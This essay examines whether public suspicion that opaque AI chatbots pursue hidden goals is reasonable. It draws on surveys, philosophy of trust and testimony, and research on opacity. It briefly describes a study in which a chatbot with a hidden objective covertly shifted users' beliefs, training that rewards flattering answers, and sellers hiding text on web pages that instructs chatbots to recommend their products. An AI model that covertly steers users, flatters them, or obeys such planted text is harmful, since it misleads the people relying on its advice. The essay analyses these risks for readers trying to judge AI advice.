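# Is it reasonable for the public to suspect opaque AI systems of pursuing hidden goals?

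## What is the suspicion, and how common is it?

Many people now encounter artificial intelligence (AI) through chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. Users cannot see how a chatbot arrives at an answer, and the companies behind it want to make money. Some users suspect that the answers serve a purpose they haven't been told about. For someone who can neither inspect the system nor test it properly, whether that is a reasonable starting point depends on what they suspect and how strongly.

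Suppose someone asks a chatbot which kettle to buy, and it recommends one, with reasons and a link. The buyer cannot tell from the reply whether this is the best kettle for the money or whether its maker paid for the mention. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found that 51% of UK adults use AI search tools to look for products, services and advice. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would soon test advertisements in the free version. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay by a security expert and a data scientist, describes "rampant speculation" among users who believe they see paid placements in the answers. This is good evidence that some users hold that belief, but weak evidence that the answers contain paid placements.

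### How a chatbot comes to behave as it does

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers build one by training a network of billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text. After each error, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Programmers don't write the rules by which the model chooses fragments. The trained model can continue almost any text, whether a sales pitch or a product test.

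The company then trains the model further to turn it into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training adjusts the model to favour the kind they preferred. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training can inadvertently reward agreeable answers, which reinforce what the user already thinks.

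The last party is the deployer, which offers the chatbot to the public. This can be the developer itself, or a shop or bank that rents the model. The deployer can add written instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. The chatbot's answer then depends on both the question and these instructions, which the user normally never sees.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults a companion chatbot called Day for a month. The researchers had written conversational goals into its instructions and disclosed them only in interviews afterwards. Some participants felt "pushed" when Day kept digging at one subject, and thought it was seizing control of the conversation when it said it was bored and moved on. "It has a mind of its own," said one participant, though much of what she had sensed was a strategy the researchers had written. Learning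 about the goals left some participants feeling more in control and others disenchanted.

Anyone with access to Day's instructions could have read its goals in plain English. Training produces no such text. If a trained model's answers tend towards some outcome, that tendency is spread across billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers can probe these numbers with partial success, but nobody can read a list of goals from them.

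Systems like this are opaque for more than one reason. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. First, companies keep some things secret, such as their system prompts and training data. Second, understanding what is public takes expertise that most people lack. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that 31% of UK adults felt able to explain how modern AI models work, which is a generous measure because it relies on self-assessment. Third, some of the workings are too complex for anyone to follow, even experts with full access. A system is opaque if any of these keeps its users from inspecting or following its workings. Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. Publishing the system prompt, for example, would end one piece of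 secrecy but leave the trained numbers as hard to follow as before.

### Hidden goals, and whose they might be

A hidden goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards and that nobody has told its users about. People can suspect a system of having one without believing that it wants anything. Smith and colleagues similarly define AI manipulation by what a system does, as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective the user cannot see. Yun and colleagues define a chatbot's agency as a capacity for goal-directed action within programmed and learned limits, and leave consciousness out of the definition.

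Behaviour can, in principle, reveal such a goal. A tester could keep the buyer's request the same and change only which manufacturer pays the chatbot's owner. If the recommended kettle changes with the payments, the chatbot is steering buyers towards the sponsor's product, whatever is happening inside it. Simple mistakes about kettles would not consistently favour anyone's interest. A preference for famous brands is harder to interpret. It may only reflect how often those brands appear in the training text, in which case it is a bias without a goal. It starts to look like a goal if the buyer objects to the price and the chatbot keeps finding new arguments for the same kettle. Ordinary users cannot run the payment test, because they see only one conversation and do not control who pays.

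People also fail to notice much of the manipulation they encounter. Smith and colleagues gave a chatbot a harmful hidden objective and had 488 people seek its advice. Some participants also saw a display that named the manipulative tactics and the incentive behind them. Their beliefs moved towards the chatbot's objective 78% less than those of people without the display, and they rated the chatbot as less well-intentioned. In an earlier trial with 12 volunteers, the steering was obvious enough for participants to notice without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. One volunteer described a feeling "that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." Because every participant in the main study faced a manipulative chatbot, the experiment cannot show how often people would suspect one that wasn't manipulative.

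If the kettle advice does serve a hidden goal, that goal could have come from three sources. The obvious one is the system's developer or deployer, which may have told the system to favour brands that pay. We can call this a company's goal.

A hidden goal could also come from the model itself. For example, the people who compared answers during training might have preferred decisive replies that ended in a purchase, and training might have turned that preference into a steady push to buy something. The model would then have a goal of its own that nobody intended and perhaps nobody at the company knows about.

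A tamperer, who may be an insider or an outsider, can also plant a goal in the system without the company's approval. An employee might slip in a line that favours a friend's firm. A kettle seller might hide text on its web page instructing chatbots to recommend its product.

The buyer would see the same reply in each case, but evidence about one suspect is of little use in judging the others. A company's record of misleading customers is relevant to what it would put into a system on purpose, but hardly at all to what training produced by accident. An honest denial from the company rules out deliberate action by the company, but not the other possible sources.

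Suspicion also varies in strength, and arguments about it go wrong when people switch from one strength to another. The weakest form is to treat a hidden goal as possible, which means only that the buyer has not ruled it out. A stronger form is to take precautions, such as reading an independent test before paying or keeping bank details out of the conversation. The strongest is to believe that the goal exists and that this chatbot is steering the buyer towards that kettle. Precautions can make sense without the belief. People lock their doors at night without thinking that a burglar is on the way, because locking a door takes little effort compared with the harm a burglary would do. A person's default stance is the mix of belief and precaution that they bring to a system before they have specific evidence about it.

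### How many people distrust AI

In the many polls about trust in AI, respondents in English-speaking countries mostly give negative answers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". About six in ten had little or no confidence (38% answered "not too much" and 21% "none"), and only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit.

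That total has not changed since August 2024, when the same two answers also came to 59%, but the parties have since diverged. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's report on the February survey, found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies, whereas two years earlier the parties had not differed meaningfully. Axios (2026) reports the same split in the Axios Harris reputation poll, where OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Since Democrats and Republicans use the same chatbots, some of this distrust must reflect politics.

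Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a separate survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned. It also found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so much of the concern may be about work rather than anyone's hidden goals.

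British opinion was similar in autumn 2026. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, and Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, put the share at three in five. Tobacco and gambling firms did far worse. The market researcher Morning Consult gets a comparable ranking in the United States. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) places AI tenth in distrust among the 198 product categories the firm tracks, with tobacco at the top. In the firm's survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026, 36% did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August.

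Two sets of findings suggest less suspicion. The first is from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an Oxford survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbot information at least somewhat on health, law, elections, climate change and public services. The respondents came from an online research panel, and 59% had a degree, so they may view the technology more favourably than the UK public does. The question was also about accuracy, and someone who thinks a chatbot usually gets the facts right may still think poorly of the company that runs it.

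Trust in ChatGPT also varies widely by country. Laughlin reports net trust, the share of people who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it, as 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. Opacity alone cannot explain these differences, because ChatGPT is equally opaque in all five countries.

### Distrust of what?

None of these figures measures belief in hidden goals. A respondent with little confidence that companies will act "responsibly" may be thinking of wrong answers, leaked data, lost jobs or carelessness. YouGov's single-question polls are just as broad. One asked Americans in November 2026 *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), and a British one in September asked how confident people were that AI companies can control their models and prevent hacking. Someone could give a low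 rating on either question without ever having wondered whether a chatbot was steering them.

People's unprompted writing gives a better idea of the suspicion than polls do. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit forums, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample by hand, and language models labelled the full collection. Trust appeared in 31% of posts, distrust in 26% and both in 1%; the rest expressed neither. The researchers sorted the distrust into seven kinds, and one post could express several.

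| Kind of distrust | What it covers | Posts | Share of distrustful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Inaccurate or inconsistent information | 56,257 | 88% |
| Incompetence | Failure to do tasks well | 42,312 | 66% |
| Unfamiliarity | Doubt because the technology is new | 24,469 | 38% |
| Opaqueness | Lack of openness about data use | 24,407 | 38% |
| Deception | Perceived dishonesty, or hallucination | 23,478 | 37% |
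| Dishonesty | Breach of ethical principles that users accept | 17,631 | 28% |
| Malevolence | Belief in harmful or malicious intent | 10,303 | 16% |

Most distrust on Reddit is a complaint that AI does not work. The "deception" category is broader than suspicion of hidden goals, because it includes hallucination, the confident invention of false facts, which requires no goal. Malevolence comes closest to a belief that a model has its own goal, and it is the rarest category. Even its 16% share may be too high, because the automatic labels for malevolence were not very accurate. In the hand-labelled sample, a majority of annotators agreed on malevolence in only 60 of the 1,046 distrustful posts, or about 6%. Suspicion of a company's goal has no separate row and would probably be counted under dishonesty or opaqueness. The posts also end six months before OpenAI announced its plan for advertisements,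 and people who post about AI on Reddit are not representative of the public.

The nearest thing to a poll on hidden goals is a March 2026 survey by the marketing firm SearchTides, which is a weak source. The firm surveyed 1,001 people in the United States about Google's AI search results. Its press release, thedam.fm's *Most Americans think Google's AI is biased* (2026), reports that seven in ten believed the results were biased towards advertisers and large brands, and only 10% called them neutral. More than 80% thought the AI filtered what they could see. Taken at face value, the survey shows that most respondents believed the results served a goal of the company's. But a question that mentions advertisers is leading, and Google sells advertising openly, so some respondents may have meant the advertisements they recognise.

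In Laughlin, by contrast, respondents chose from a long list of statements about US AI companies. Some 31% agreed that the companies put profit before the public good, 30% that their products have served or will serve mass surveillance, and 13% that they are upfront about limitations and risks. These views concern the companies' motives and candour. They would make a hidden goal less surprising, but someone could hold all of them and still think the kettle advice is honest. There seems to be no representative survey that asks people directly whether a chatbot's answers steer them towards an undisclosed aim, and whether they blame the company, the model or someone who tampered with it.

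### Using what one distrusts

Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. In Pew's February survey, 49% of US adults used chatbots, and 42% of those users asked them for medical advice. In Morning Consult's tracking, use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after average trust in the leading AI brands began to fall in late 2025. In figures from DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, while 74% worried that its information might be inaccurate. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest* found that 41% of the public were afraid of AI, but that the public expected to use it anyway.

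People can rely on a tool for a particular job without thinking well of its maker, and its advice may be useful even if it is biased. Convenience also matters a lot. EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026) cites a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,085 US adults, which found that ads in AI search results would undermine trust for a majority of users. Yet ASD Market Week's *AI Shopping's Two-Tier Future* reports that when PSE Consulting asked 4,250 consumers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about shopping assistants, 43% would use a free one even if advertising influenced its recommendations, and 27% would pay for an impartial one. Those 43% accept a company's goal in exchange for a free service, but they knew about the influence from the question, so the goal was no longer hidden.

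People take precautions less consistently than their distrust would suggest. In a YouGov survey of December 2025, 72% of Britons would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, a precaution people can take whatever they think of anyone's motives. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes another precaution. Among the Americans in Pew's survey who use no chatbot, 54% gave worry about their personal information as a major reason, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy, and 60% were not interested. Pew did not offer hidden aims as a possible reason.

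The most important precaution for the kettle buyer would be to check the answers. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, found that 35.5% of users rarely or never check a reply that sounds confident. F-Secure sells security software, so it benefits from worrying results. But the finding is consistent with the SearchTides responses. Most of those respondents thought Google's AI favoured advertisers, and 73% still preferred Google to ChatGPT for everyday searches.

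## Should trust be given until it is lost, or withheld until it is earned?

Someone using a chatbot for the first time has no specific evidence about whether to trust it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person in that position should start by trusting or by withholding trust. They mostly had human speakers in mind, so we need to check whether those arguments apply to chatbots.

### Believing what one is told

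Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, the philosophical term for what other people say or write. Most people know their date of birth and the distance to the Moon, for example, only because they were told. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought listeners were entitled to start by believing what they hear. His *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) describes two natural tendencies that fit each other. People tend to say what they think is true, since lying takes a motive and some effort, and they tend to believe what others tell them.

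David Hume wanted evidence before trusting testimony. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that our only reason to believe witnesses is our experience that their reports usually match the facts. Experience also teaches us when to be suspicious, for example when witnesses contradict one another or have a stake in what they say. Hume thought testimony is worth something partly because people are "sensible to shame, when detected in a falsehood".

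F-Secure's survey suggests that people are still ready to believe what they are told when the speaker is a chatbot, but a language model lacks the other half of Reid's pairing, a natural tendency to say what it thinks. It gets some accuracy from training text whose writers mostly meant what they wrote, though its later training favours whatever answers people prefer. It also lacks the shame that Hume expected people to feel when caught in a falsehood. A chatbot caught recommending a bad kettle loses nothing, and its maker's reputation is at risk only if somebody finds out.

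Later defenders of Reid's side relied less on human nature. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody can meet Hume's demand. To check whether reports generally match the facts, a person would have to observe the facts first-hand, and nobody has observed more than a small fraction of them. Anyone who appeals to "our" experience is relying on other people's reports. Coady also imagined a community whose reports never matched the facts. Visitors could not learn its language, because they could not link its words to things, and could not even tell that its members were making reports. A language therefore works only if a fair amount of what its speakers say is true.

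Neither argument gives much reason to trust a chatbot by default. People cannot avoid relying on human testimony, but they can do without chatbots, as everyone did until a few years ago, and they can compare a chatbot's answers with other sources. A chatbot also uses a language whose words already have meanings, so buyers would understand its kettle recommendations even if all of them were false.

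The American philosopher Tyler Burge offered a more abstract defence in *Content Preservation* (1993), arguing that a person may accept anything they understand that is presented to them as true, unless stronger reasons count against it. He reasoned that an intelligible message indicates a rational source, and that the function of reason is to reach the truth. Liars can be rational too, but Burge replied that a liar puts a special interest ahead of that function, so lying departs from the normal case. This argument fits machines better than Reid's or Coady's, because it does not depend on shame or a shared life, and a chatbot's messages derive from the reasoning of the people who wrote its training text. But a company that earns money from recommendations has the sort of special interest that Burge treated as the exception, and how much that interest proves is a further question.

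Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, defended a more modest version of Hume's position in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She gave up on justifying testimony as a whole, but argued that a listener can still assess whether a particular speaker is sincere and competent on a given occasion, and that anyone who believes without doing so is gullible. Much of this assessment is unconscious, as when a listener notices a shifty manner. A chatbot has no manner to notice, and its prose is as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. The experiment by Smith and colleagues suggested that users also tend to miss the signs of manipulation without help. Users can instead judge a chatbot by its track record, but correct answers about history are weak evidence for the reliability of answers for which a manufacturer might pay, and the company can change the model or its instructions overnight.

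By Fricker's standard, then, the buyer should neither believe the recommendation nor conclude that it is slanted. Reid's followers and Hume's disagree about whether a listener without evidence may believe what she is told, but neither side thinks that a lack of evidence is a reason to disbelieve it. Anyone who starts by suspecting a hidden goal needs some other argument.

### What distrust adds to not trusting

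People rely on chairs and the weather without trusting them, at least in the sense that interests most philosophers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that a collapsing shelf disappoints its owner, while a person who breaks trust betrays someone. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, with no view about its motives. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust.

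Annette Baier, a New Zealand philosopher whose 1986 essay started much of the modern debate, thought that trust differs from other reliance because it counts on people's goodwill, which leaves us exposed if that goodwill runs out or turns into ill will. The American political scientist Russell Hardin thought the difference lay in interest. As Starke and Ienca summarise his theory in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, I trust you when I judge that you have encapsulated my interest, meaning that you have reasons of your own to act as I expect. The British philosopher Katherine Hawley thought trust required commitment. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and I eat what is left over, I rely on her, but she owes me no apology if she finishes it one day, because she never committed to feeding me.

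The kettle buyer may trust the company in one of these senses but not another. Few customers believe that a large firm cares about them personally, so Baier's kind of trust would be rare. Hardin's kind is easier, because the buyer need only think that the firm wants her to come back. Hawley's kind requires her to believe that the firm has committed to giving honest advice, and to rely on it to do so.

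Hawley also gave one of the few worked-out theories of distrust. As D'Cruz explains in *Trust and Distrust* (2020), Hawley thought that we distrust people when we believe they have a commitment but refuse to rely on them to meet it. She did not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne the next Friday, but it would have been offensive to say she distrusted them to do it, because they had made no commitment to. D'Cruz thinks this theory may be incomplete. A financier who bets that borrowers will default believes they will break their commitments, but he hardly seems to distrust them, since he profits if they do. Perhaps distrust also involves a defensive stance towards a threat.

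The most important point for choosing a default is that people can lack trust in a party without distrusting it. D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues to do financial planning, because he knows nothing about how well they would do it. Withholding trust until a party has earned it is therefore different from distrusting it until then, and much of the advice not to trust AI recommends only withholding trust. Polls blur the two, and some of the Americans who told Morning Consult that they did not trust AI at all may have been waiting until they knew more.

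There is a good reason to trust people before they have earned it, which is that trust can encourage them to become trustworthy. A parent may give a teenager an important task in the hope that being relied on will make the teenager reliable. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. The same reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, because a buyer's confidence gives it no motive to deserve that confidence. The company behind it may respond to the confidence of millions of customers, but it won't notice a single buyer's.

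### Is it a mistake to distrust a machine?

Several philosophers hold that it is a category mistake to talk of trusting an AI system, which would make it a mistake to talk of distrusting one too. Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey their arguments in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Some argue that trust requires goodwill, which a chatbot lacks, or obligations, which it cannot bear or be blamed for failing to meet. On this view, people can only rely on an AI system, based on how likely they think it is to perform. Mark Ryan, one of the philosophers discussed, would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also worries that developers will use talk of trust to blame their software for their own actions.

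Not everyone accepts this. Karen Jones, whose theory of trust is close to Baier's, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. Georg Starke and colleagues argue that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency. They compare these systems to a Berlin key, which a tenant cannot take out of the lock without locking the door, so the key itself helps keep the building shut. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can carry responsibility. Their doubt seems right, since a tenant would hold the landlord responsible for a problem with the key.

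That suggests looking for the people behind the system. In Philip Nickel's account, which Durán and Pozzi also describe, a doctor who lets an AI system settle a medical question trusts its designers through it, and the designers bear an obligation concerning the system. Margit Sutrop goes further, holding that trust in AI can only be trust in the humans who develop it.

By Hawley's test, a suspicious kettle buyer distrusts the company in the full sense if it has told customers that its recommendations are impartial and she expects it to break that commitment. If the company openly ranks paying brands first, she can decline to rely on the ranking without distrusting anybody. She may also fear a tamperer, but a tamperer has promised her nothing, so she can distrust only the company's undertaking to keep tamperers out. The model has made no commitment either, even if it writes that it will be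 honest with her. She may expect its answers to favour a goal of its own and refuse to rely on them, but any distrust she has is of the company's assurance that it tested the model.

According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all. But companies make explicit promises in their policies and advertisements, and customers expect an apology when a company breaks one, so her test works at least for particular promises. *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022) presents a looser theory that would cover more cases, because it defines trust by what the other party ought to do. If distrust follows the same pattern, the buyer could distrust a company that never promised impartiality, provided it ought to be impartial anyway.

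If the category-mistake argument is right, trusting the chatbot is as much a mistake as distrusting it. But the chatbot's answers could still favour an undisclosed aim, just as a rigged scale gives customers short weight without having motives.

### Distrust as a civic virtue

Krishnamurthy argues in *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015) that distrust can protect democracy, though most writing on democracy treats it as a threat. She defines distrust as a confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act as justice requires, and takes her theory from Martin Luther King's account of the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Birmingham's merchants had promised to remove the humiliating racial signs from their stores, but they took down only a few and later put them back. King became confident that white moderates would not act unless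 pushed, and he and his supporters turned to sit-ins, boycotts and marches, which helped bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Krishnamurthy compares this distrust to the checks and balances that James Madison wanted in the American constitution as a defence against tyranny.

King distrusted the moderates because they were passive, even though he believed they had goodwill. By his standard, someone can distrust an AI company without thinking it wicked. He also didn't trust Birmingham's police commissioner, Bull Connor, for showing some restraint in public, because he thought Connor's reasons were strategic. Hardin, by contrast, would let us trust anyone whose incentives reliably lead them to treat us well. As Krishnamurthy reads King, a company that treats its customers well only while doing so is profitable has not earned their trust, though they may rely on it.

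However, the example does not justify suspicion by default, because King distrusted people who had broken a promise, after long experience of similar broken promises. For cases without such reasons, Krishnamurthy describes an agnostic attitude of "wait and see". She also says that distrust is valuable mainly because it moves people to act, and that it may fail to do so. In *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, Matthes (2015) adds that someone might be confident that an institution is unjust and still rely on it, which he thinks could end in apathy. He prefers Hawley's theory because it makes the refusal to rely part of distrust. He also regards a healthy distrust of elected representatives as part of democracy itself, whether or not it stops a tyrant on a given occasion. Many AI users are in the position that worries him. They distrust the companies but keep using the products, and distrust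 that they keep private does not restrain the companies.

Madison's checks are a better model for a default. They bind every official, including the honest ones, so a citizen can want them without believing that any particular one is corrupt. Hardin, whom D'Cruz quotes, wrote that "the beginning of political and economic liberalism is distrust". Rules that open AI systems to outside inspection could have the same basis. People could support them as precautions without believing that any system has a hidden goal.

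Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, defend distrust of AI in particular. By healthy distrust they mean a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a specific use of an AI system in its social setting. Their main example is a health insurer that uses a scoring system to predict customers' illnesses, then charges some customers more or refuses to cover them. They argue that a customer may have good reason to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer gains from overestimating the risk (whether or not it does so), because the customer has little insight into the scoring, or because a machine should never make such a decision.

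Those reasons support different conclusions. A customer who objects to machines making the decision is not suspecting a hidden goal, and would object just as much if every step of the score were public. The insurer's profit motive is a reason to check, but the certificate is evidence against suspicion, and the authors allow in their proviso that the insurer may be innocent. The customer's position is the strongest support for their case. They borrow a distinction from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a risk comes from one's own decision and a danger from outside it. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the score, while the customer faces a danger. The kettle buyer can shop elsewhere, but a sick person may have no other insurer.

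Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues argue in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023) that marginalised people may reasonably demand more evidence before giving their trust, because those with little money or security lose more when it proves misplaced. Two people can therefore reasonably take different stances towards the same system. The stakes affect how much proof or protection each should want, but not the probability that the system has a hidden goal.

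Paaßen and colleagues also accept that distrust depends on trusting something else. A doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis trusts her own experience of the disease, and a buyer who doubts the kettle advice trusts a consumer magazine. People with neither experience nor an alternative source have little to guide their distrust. Even people with both may be unable to act on their distrust, for instance when an employer requires them to use the system.

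### The wrong of distrusting without cause

D'Cruz thinks philosophers focus on the dangers of trusting and neglect those of distrusting. Distrust can be self-confirming. People who distrust someone interpret that person's ambiguous acts in the worst way, and they keep away, so they never see how the person would have responded to trust. Those under suspicion may also give up trying to deserve better. Distrust is also an insult. Following Hawley, D'Cruz points out that wrongly distrusting someone calls for an apology, which misjudging their reliability normally would not.

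Unwarranted distrust harms some groups more than others. In a field experiment by Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky (2017), Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. D'Cruz proposes a remedy he calls humble trust, which involves doubting one's own feelings of trust and distrust, being curious about who might respond well to trust, and committing to avoid distrusting the trustworthy.

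Suspicion of a company like this can wrong its staff. An engineer who worked honestly on product recommendations may resent the assumption that they are rigged. The company itself, unlike the rejected guest, asked the public to rely on it and can answer distrust with evidence that only it holds. A user who keeps her doubts to herself does the company little harm, but a newspaper that accuses it without evidence may do a lot. Suspicion can wrong a chatbot only if the chatbot has experiences or interests of its own. People commonly assume that it has neither, but this is disputed.

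Unwarranted distrust can harm the person who holds it. Starke and Ienca warn that in medicine it can deprive a patient of an accurate diagnosis. They also argue that people can distrust an untrustworthy system for bad reasons, just as they can trust a good doctor merely because he is a remote friend of their sister-in-law. Someone convinced that a chatbot serves advertisers, for example, can take a recommendation for a famous brand as proof and one for an obscure brand as a disguise. If a scandal later proves her right, that alone does not make her original suspicion reasonable.

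### Vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues, describes an alternative to starting from either trust or distrust. Speakers often have different interests from their listeners, and would exploit listeners who believed everything until listening was no longer worthwhile. Sperber and his colleagues argue that communication survives because listeners filter what they hear, judging the source by whether it seems competent and well-disposed, and the content by how well it fits what they already believe.

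Most vigilance takes little effort. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a busy street, where people don't expect strangers to barge into them but still notice someone who isn't looking where he is going. They see vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with trust. For a chatbot user, it means checking answers in proportion to the stakes, without assuming bad intent. Someone buying a kettle might glance at an independent test, while someone considering a change of medication might call their doctor.

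Checking up on people can damage a relationship. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who secretly drives behind a friend to make sure the friend goes straight home has stopped trusting them. But buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car leaves the trust intact. A chatbot user has no such relationship to protect, so someone who asks a chatbot which kettle to buy can check the answer against a product test in a few minutes without offending anyone.

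Vigilance may not work well on a machine. Paaßen and colleagues think it unlikely that the mechanisms people developed for detecting dishonesty in one another can play a major role with AI. They discuss the psychologist Ruth Mayo's proposal that people pause to consider whether a message is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. As Mayo notes, this helps mainly those who already know something about the subject, and people often consult a chatbot because they don't. Judging the source is no easier, since a chatbot writes with a fluency that, in a human adviser, would suggest years of experience. A user may never feel uneasy, so she has to decide in advance which answers to check, and check them against something the chatbot's owner does not control. A second chatbot may not be enough, because both can read text that a seller has hidden on a web page.

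## Does being unable to look inside a system justify suspecting it?

A vigilant user checks a chatbot's answers without assuming that anything is wrong with them. Some people go further and treat the fact that they can't see inside the chatbot as a reason to think it is steering them. For the kettle buyer, the argument runs as follows:

1. The buyer cannot inspect how the chatbot arrives at its recommendations.
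2. Someone who cannot inspect how a system arrives at its recommendations cannot rule out that it serves a hidden goal.
3. Someone who cannot rule out a hidden goal should expect one.
4. The buyer should therefore expect the chatbot to serve a hidden goal.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Secrecy, lack of expertise or complexity keeps nearly every user from understanding how a chatbot works. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) add that opacity makes particular behaviours harder, perhaps impossible, to rule out.

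The third premise is the weak one. The buyer cannot rule out that the chatbot favours one manufacturer, that it favours that manufacturer's rival, or that it secretly puts her interests ahead of its owner's. If she should expect every goal she cannot rule out, she should expect all three, which contradict one another. An observation supports a suspicion only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. The numbers inside a large language model are unreadable in both cases, so her inability to read them is no evidence that the model is steering her. A system prompt that the company chooses to keep secret may be some evidence, because a company with something to hide has an extra reason for secrecy. But that evidence comes from the company's choice, not from the opacity itself.

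### Opacity that nobody can cure

Philosophers call the buyer's position epistemic opacity, and the usual definition comes from Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. As Koskinen (2023) explains in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything relevant to it. Often that person could learn what they're missing, but the opacity is essential if they never could, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow, and Koskinen thinks the same is true of many systems built by machine learning.

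Essential opacity limits what the people behind a system can vouch for. Koskinen notes that when we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers and builders rather than the bridge. That makes sense because some of them understand how it stays up. No accountable person fully understands how an essentially opaque system works. The chatbot's developers know whether they told it to favour a brand, but they, like the buyer, have to rely on tests to find out whether training produced such a preference.

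Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that trust requires transparency, and that it would be more fruitful to make the people and institutions around an AI system more trustworthy than to wait for techniques that make the system transparent. Even if he is right, the buyer has only lost a reason to trust the chatbot, which is different from having a reason to distrust it.

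### Judging a system by its results

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people can be justified in believing a system's results without seeing inside it. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood optics. Computational reliabilism, which Durán developed earlier with Nico Formanek, applies the theory to computers. In Durán and Jongsma's example, a system calculates doses of chemotherapy by a method that no doctor can follow. The doctors can still be justified in believing that a dose is right, because the system gives trustworthy results most of the time.

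The hard part is showing that a system is reliable, for which computational reliabilism offers four indicators. Developers can compare the system's output with known solutions and experimental data. They can vary a model's assumptions to see whether a result depends on a quirk of the model. They can look at how earlier systems of the same kind succeeded or failed in use, and experts can judge the results. Durán and Jongsma would add transparency, but they doubt that it could replace the others. Programs meant to explain an opaque system are usually opaque themselves, so a user who relies on one still depends on a program they can't see into.

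A system's reliability can justify believing its warnings, but not always a particular response to them. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and put safety first, so the system's reliability can't settle which of them is right.

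For a system with a good record, this is a strong reply to the argument from opacity, since it gives users a reason to trust what they cannot inspect. But someone has to be able to tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and that is often hard when the worry is hidden goals. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary system that has learned to suspect serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the system keeps making the same diagnosis, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have done any harm. Because the patients recover, each operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would expose the mistake.

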